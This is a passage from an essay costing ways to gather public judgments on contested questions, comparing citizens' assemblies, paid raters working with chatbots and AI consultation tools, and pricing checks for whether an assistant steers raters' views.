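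How long a change lasts doesn't show whether good arguments caused it. A one-sided argument can stick because people never hear the reply, and a good argument can fade because people forget it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted participants again months later, in September 2026. The arguments were no worse by then, but the AI's effect on participants' policy views had fallen from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4.

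A more informative test would combine the best opposing case, the third of the five checks, with an explanation of how the assistant chose its points. A warning alone would not be enough, because it can make people reject good arguments along with bad ones and doesn't give them the arguments the assistant left out. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. Those who had read that ChatGPT was biased against their party were less persuaded by its attempts to correct the misconception.

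## What each route costs once its safeguards are counted

Checking whether an assistant has steered people takes extra raters and time, which reduces the savings that make these systems attractive. But the difference in price between the cheapest and most expensive ways of collecting judgments is large. A quick verdict costs less than a dollar, and one Scottish citizens' assembly cost nearly £2 million.

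### What an assembly pays for

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear from experts, discuss an issue with professional facilitators and make recommendations. The Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies* cites an international database in which assemblies have, on average, 85 members, meet for nine days and cost £758,094. Citizens' juries, a smaller version, average 46 members, five days and £83,932. That is about £990 per person per day for an assembly and £365 for a jury. Only some organizers reported their costs.

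Members of citizens' assemblies give a lot of time. The 47 people who produced the Citizens' Assembly on Social Care's *Recommendations for funding social care* (2019) met for 28 hours, a total of 1,316 person-hours. Culver City, California (2026) reports that 60 residents gave more than 1,500 hours to its first assembly.

Yet little of the money goes to the members. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland costs and Ministerial Papers* (2023) breaks down the bill for Scotland's Climate Assembly:

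| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | £893,985 | 45% |
| Contracts and services, including recruitment and facilitation | £613,786 | 31% |
| Research | £199,819 | 10% |
| Gifts, travel and subsistence for members and conveners | £179,114 | 9% |
| IT, office costs and administration | £61,609 | 3% |
| Publications and engagement | £18,464 | 1% |

An AI facilitator could replace part of the second item, but most of the cost would remain. This total is also incomplete, because the government did not record the time its existing staff spent on the assembly. Such omissions can be large. According to New America's *Dollars for Democracy*, an assembly in Fort Collins, Colorado, had a budget of $150,000, but private support and volunteered staff time brought its value closer to $500,000.

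Meeting online saves money even without AI. An earlier assembly on Scotland's future had a budget of £1.37 million for six meetings in person, but it moved online after four because of the pandemic. It cost £0.938 million, about a third less than planned. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* attributes the saving mainly to the move. Some of the savings from an online AI project therefore come from meeting online rather than from AI.

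### Pay per judgment

Li and colleagues, who tested the questioning chatbot, paid participants $20 an hour, plus a $2 bonus for the quarter who wrote the most messages. The table applies the hourly rate to every route. Developers may pay much less, or much more for specialists, but the cost ratios between routes would stay the same if they paid everyone the same hourly rate.

| Route | Minutes per person | Pay per person |
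|---|---|---|
| Unaided fact-check | 2.4 | $0.79 |
| Reflection with a chatbot | 7 | $2.33 |
| Judging a debate between two AIs | 11 | $3.67 |
| One question in an AI-mediated group | 15 | $5.00 |
| Reflection, group discussion and questionnaires | 30 | $10.00 |

The fact-checking time comes from Jain and colleagues, whose unaided raters completed 25.2 ratings an hour. The debate time comes from the COVID-19 study, and the group time from the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly. A mediated group of five costs $25 per question and produces five individual opinions and one group statement. A majority verdict from three unaided fact-checkers costs $2.38, about the same as one person's session with the chatbot.

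Usable judgments can cost more than these figures. Jain and colleagues' 475 unaided raters worked for about 790 hours, but the analysis used only each person's first 28 tasks, to even out differences in speed. That left about 10,500 ratings, an average of 4.5 paid minutes for each one kept. A developer could keep the extra ratings, but losses are harder to avoid in group work, where one person leaving can spoil the session for everyone. Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 people, of whom 1,173 were in groups that finished.

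The AI probably adds little to the cost. Consult, a tool the UK government built to sort responses to public consultations by theme, processed more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry for £240, or about half a penny each. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The same announcement values 75,000 days of this kind of work at £20 million, or £267 a day. At that rate, the checking cost about £780, more than three times as much as running the model. A seven-minute conversation takes more computation than sorting one response, but even at ten times the price it would cost 5p, compared with $2.33 for the rater's time.

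### What field projects have saved

The broadest review of AI in public participation is the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, produced with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. It covers 50 cases from 22 countries and lists lower costs among AI's benefits, but finds that governments mostly use these tools ad hoc or in pilots.

There is little evidence of actual savings. The OECD's chapter on applications, *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, gives few figures. One comes from Cambridge, England, where council staff estimated that an AI tool had halved the time they needed to analyze residents' comments. The chapter also says that Consult could save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year if the government used it for every consultation. The government's own figure is 75,000 days, which seems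 more likely, since £20 million for 75,000 hours would mean paying £267 an hour for routine analysis. Either way, the figure is a projection. The chapter cautions that its findings don't generalize beyond the cases it examined.

Automating the sorting could still be worthwhile, because a consultation with 30,000 responses typically occupies 25 analysts for three months. But it reduces only the cost of processing views people have already given, not the cost of having them think the question through.

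Waves, a €1 million trial that the British think tank Demos ran with funding from Google.org, also tried to lower the cost of deliberation. Its first site was the London borough of Camden, where residents discussed adult social care between September 2025 and March 2026. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) puts the delivery budget at £31,500 for more than 1,500 residents, or about £21 each.

Most of the residents in that average spent 10 or 11 minutes on an online survey. Only a panel of 41, of whom 30 returned for the final phase, heard from experts and discussed the issue at length. Divided among the panel alone, the whole budget comes to about £770 per member. The budget also excludes evaluation, final reporting and the time of council and Demos staff. In Scotland's Climate Assembly, the secretariat and research made up more than half the cost, so the excluded costs could exceed the budget.

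AI also probably doesn't account for much of the low price. The panel tried a discussion platform that was supposed to need fewer facilitators, but people still had to help run the discussions and verify the platform's AI analysis. Hardly anyone used an AI tool that answered questions using a library of trusted documents. For the final phase, the panel went back to ordinary video calls. Camden Council's report to its cabinet, *We Care* (2026), credits the high turnout to active outreach and trusted community groups, and says the council still prefers to hold such events at least partly in person.

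### Pricing the safeguards

Suppose a developer wants judgments on 1,000 contested questions, each from one rater who has spent seven minutes with a questioning chatbot. At $20 an hour, this takes 117 hours and costs $2,333. The developer could then add four safeguards, using different raters for each of the first three:

- An unaided control, in which a rater spends the same seven minutes on the question without AI.
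- A second assistant with a different leaning, also for seven minutes.
- An opposing case, in which a rater hears both sides argued for 11 minutes. Half the raters hear one side first, and the rest hear the other side first.
- A re-test two weeks later, in which all four raters answer again. I assume this takes as long as an unaided fact-check, 2.4 minutes each. The unaided rater has to be included because answers also change without AI.

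| | Minutes per question | Pay if all 1,000 are checked | Pay if a random 100 are checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judgments | 7.0 | $2,333 | $2,333 |
| Unaided control | 7.0 | $2,333 | $233 |
| Second assistant | 7.0 | $2,333 | $233 |
| Opposing case | 11.0 | $3,667 | $367 |
| Re-test | 9.5 | $3,175 | $317 |
| Total | 41.5 | $13,841 | $3,484 |

Running every safeguard on every question makes the project about six times as expensive. Running them on a random tenth adds about half to the original cost. (The last column differs from its total by a dollar because of rounding.)

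The cheaper version is less precise. If about half of raters answer yes, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two assistants is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions checked. This gives 14 percentage points for 100 questions and 4 for 1,000. Comparing the assistants on the same questions should narrow the margin somewhat. A random tenth would easily reveal a gap like the 55 points in the invented kidney example, but it could miss a lean of 5 points, which might still matter if the same assistant advises every rater.

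The margin of error depends on how many questions the developer checks, not on their share of the total. With 100,000 judgments, checking a random 1,000 would still cost about $11,500, adding only 5% to the bill. A large developer therefore can't easily use cost as a reason to skip these checks.

The developer also learns less from checking every question than one might expect. With one rater in each condition, different verdicts on a question may only reflect differences between the two raters, so the developer still wouldn't know which verdicts the assistant had changed. I think the sample is better value for most projects, but the developer should check extra questions on any topic that is especially worrying. If 20 of the 1,000 questions concern organ transplants, for example, a random sample of 100 will include only about two of them.

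Questions within a topic should be chosen at random. Routing by confidence cut the fact-checkers' workload by 85%, but it could miss a consistent bias.

Some people also drop out before a re-test. If raters returned at the same rate as Camden's panel, the developer would need to start with 137 people in each condition to re-test 100. Those who return may differ from those who don't.

None of these figures includes the staff time needed to build the second assistant, prepare the opposing cases and analyze the results. Planted factual errors, which test for over-reliance, add little rating time if they replace ordinary items, but staff have to write them and establish the correct answers. At the UK government's rate of £267 a day, ten days of this work would cost £2,670, more than the roughly $1,150 that the sampled safeguards add in raters' pay. Staff time could therefore be the main expense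 in a small project.

The money could instead go to more quick verdicts. A thousand unaided verdicts at the fact-checking speed cost $794, so the budget for the $3,484 version would buy about four per question. That may be the better use of the money for clear-cut questions, but extra verdicts don't correct a mistake that raters share.

### What the lower price leaves out

The fully checked version takes 692 hours of participants' time, about half as much as the Citizens' Assembly on Social Care took. But the assembly spent all its hours on one subject, while the raters would spend minutes on each of 1,000 subjects.

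One difference is expert testimony, which Camden's panel heard from specialists at health policy institutes and a carers' organization, among others. But when members brainstormed ideas for improving care, nobody checked at that stage which were feasible or already in place, and the council later found it was already doing most of them. A rater who talks to a chatbot that only asks questions would have even less protection against this. Adding testimony needn't be expensive, because experts can write or record it once for all raters, but someone must still make sure it is balanced, as an advisory group often does for assemblies.

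Personal contact is harder to replace. In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, a facilitator describes how Camden's panelists ran their own small-group discussions while software nudged those who hadn't spoken. The groups improved with practice, and between 83% and 93% of participants said they'd had opportunities to share their ideas. But there were long silences, and some people found even 10 to 15 minutes of discussion too long. Several wanted to see one another during the audio-only discussions, and Demos concluded that video was key to building relationships.

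A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot's answer is harmful may not need raters to form relationships. Those relationships matter more if the developer wants to say that the public made the decision. An assembly's budget pays for random selection, support for people who couldn't otherwise attend, and enough time for members to question the experts and one another. A thousand short sessions with whoever signed up on a rating platform don't provide these things, even with every safeguard in place.
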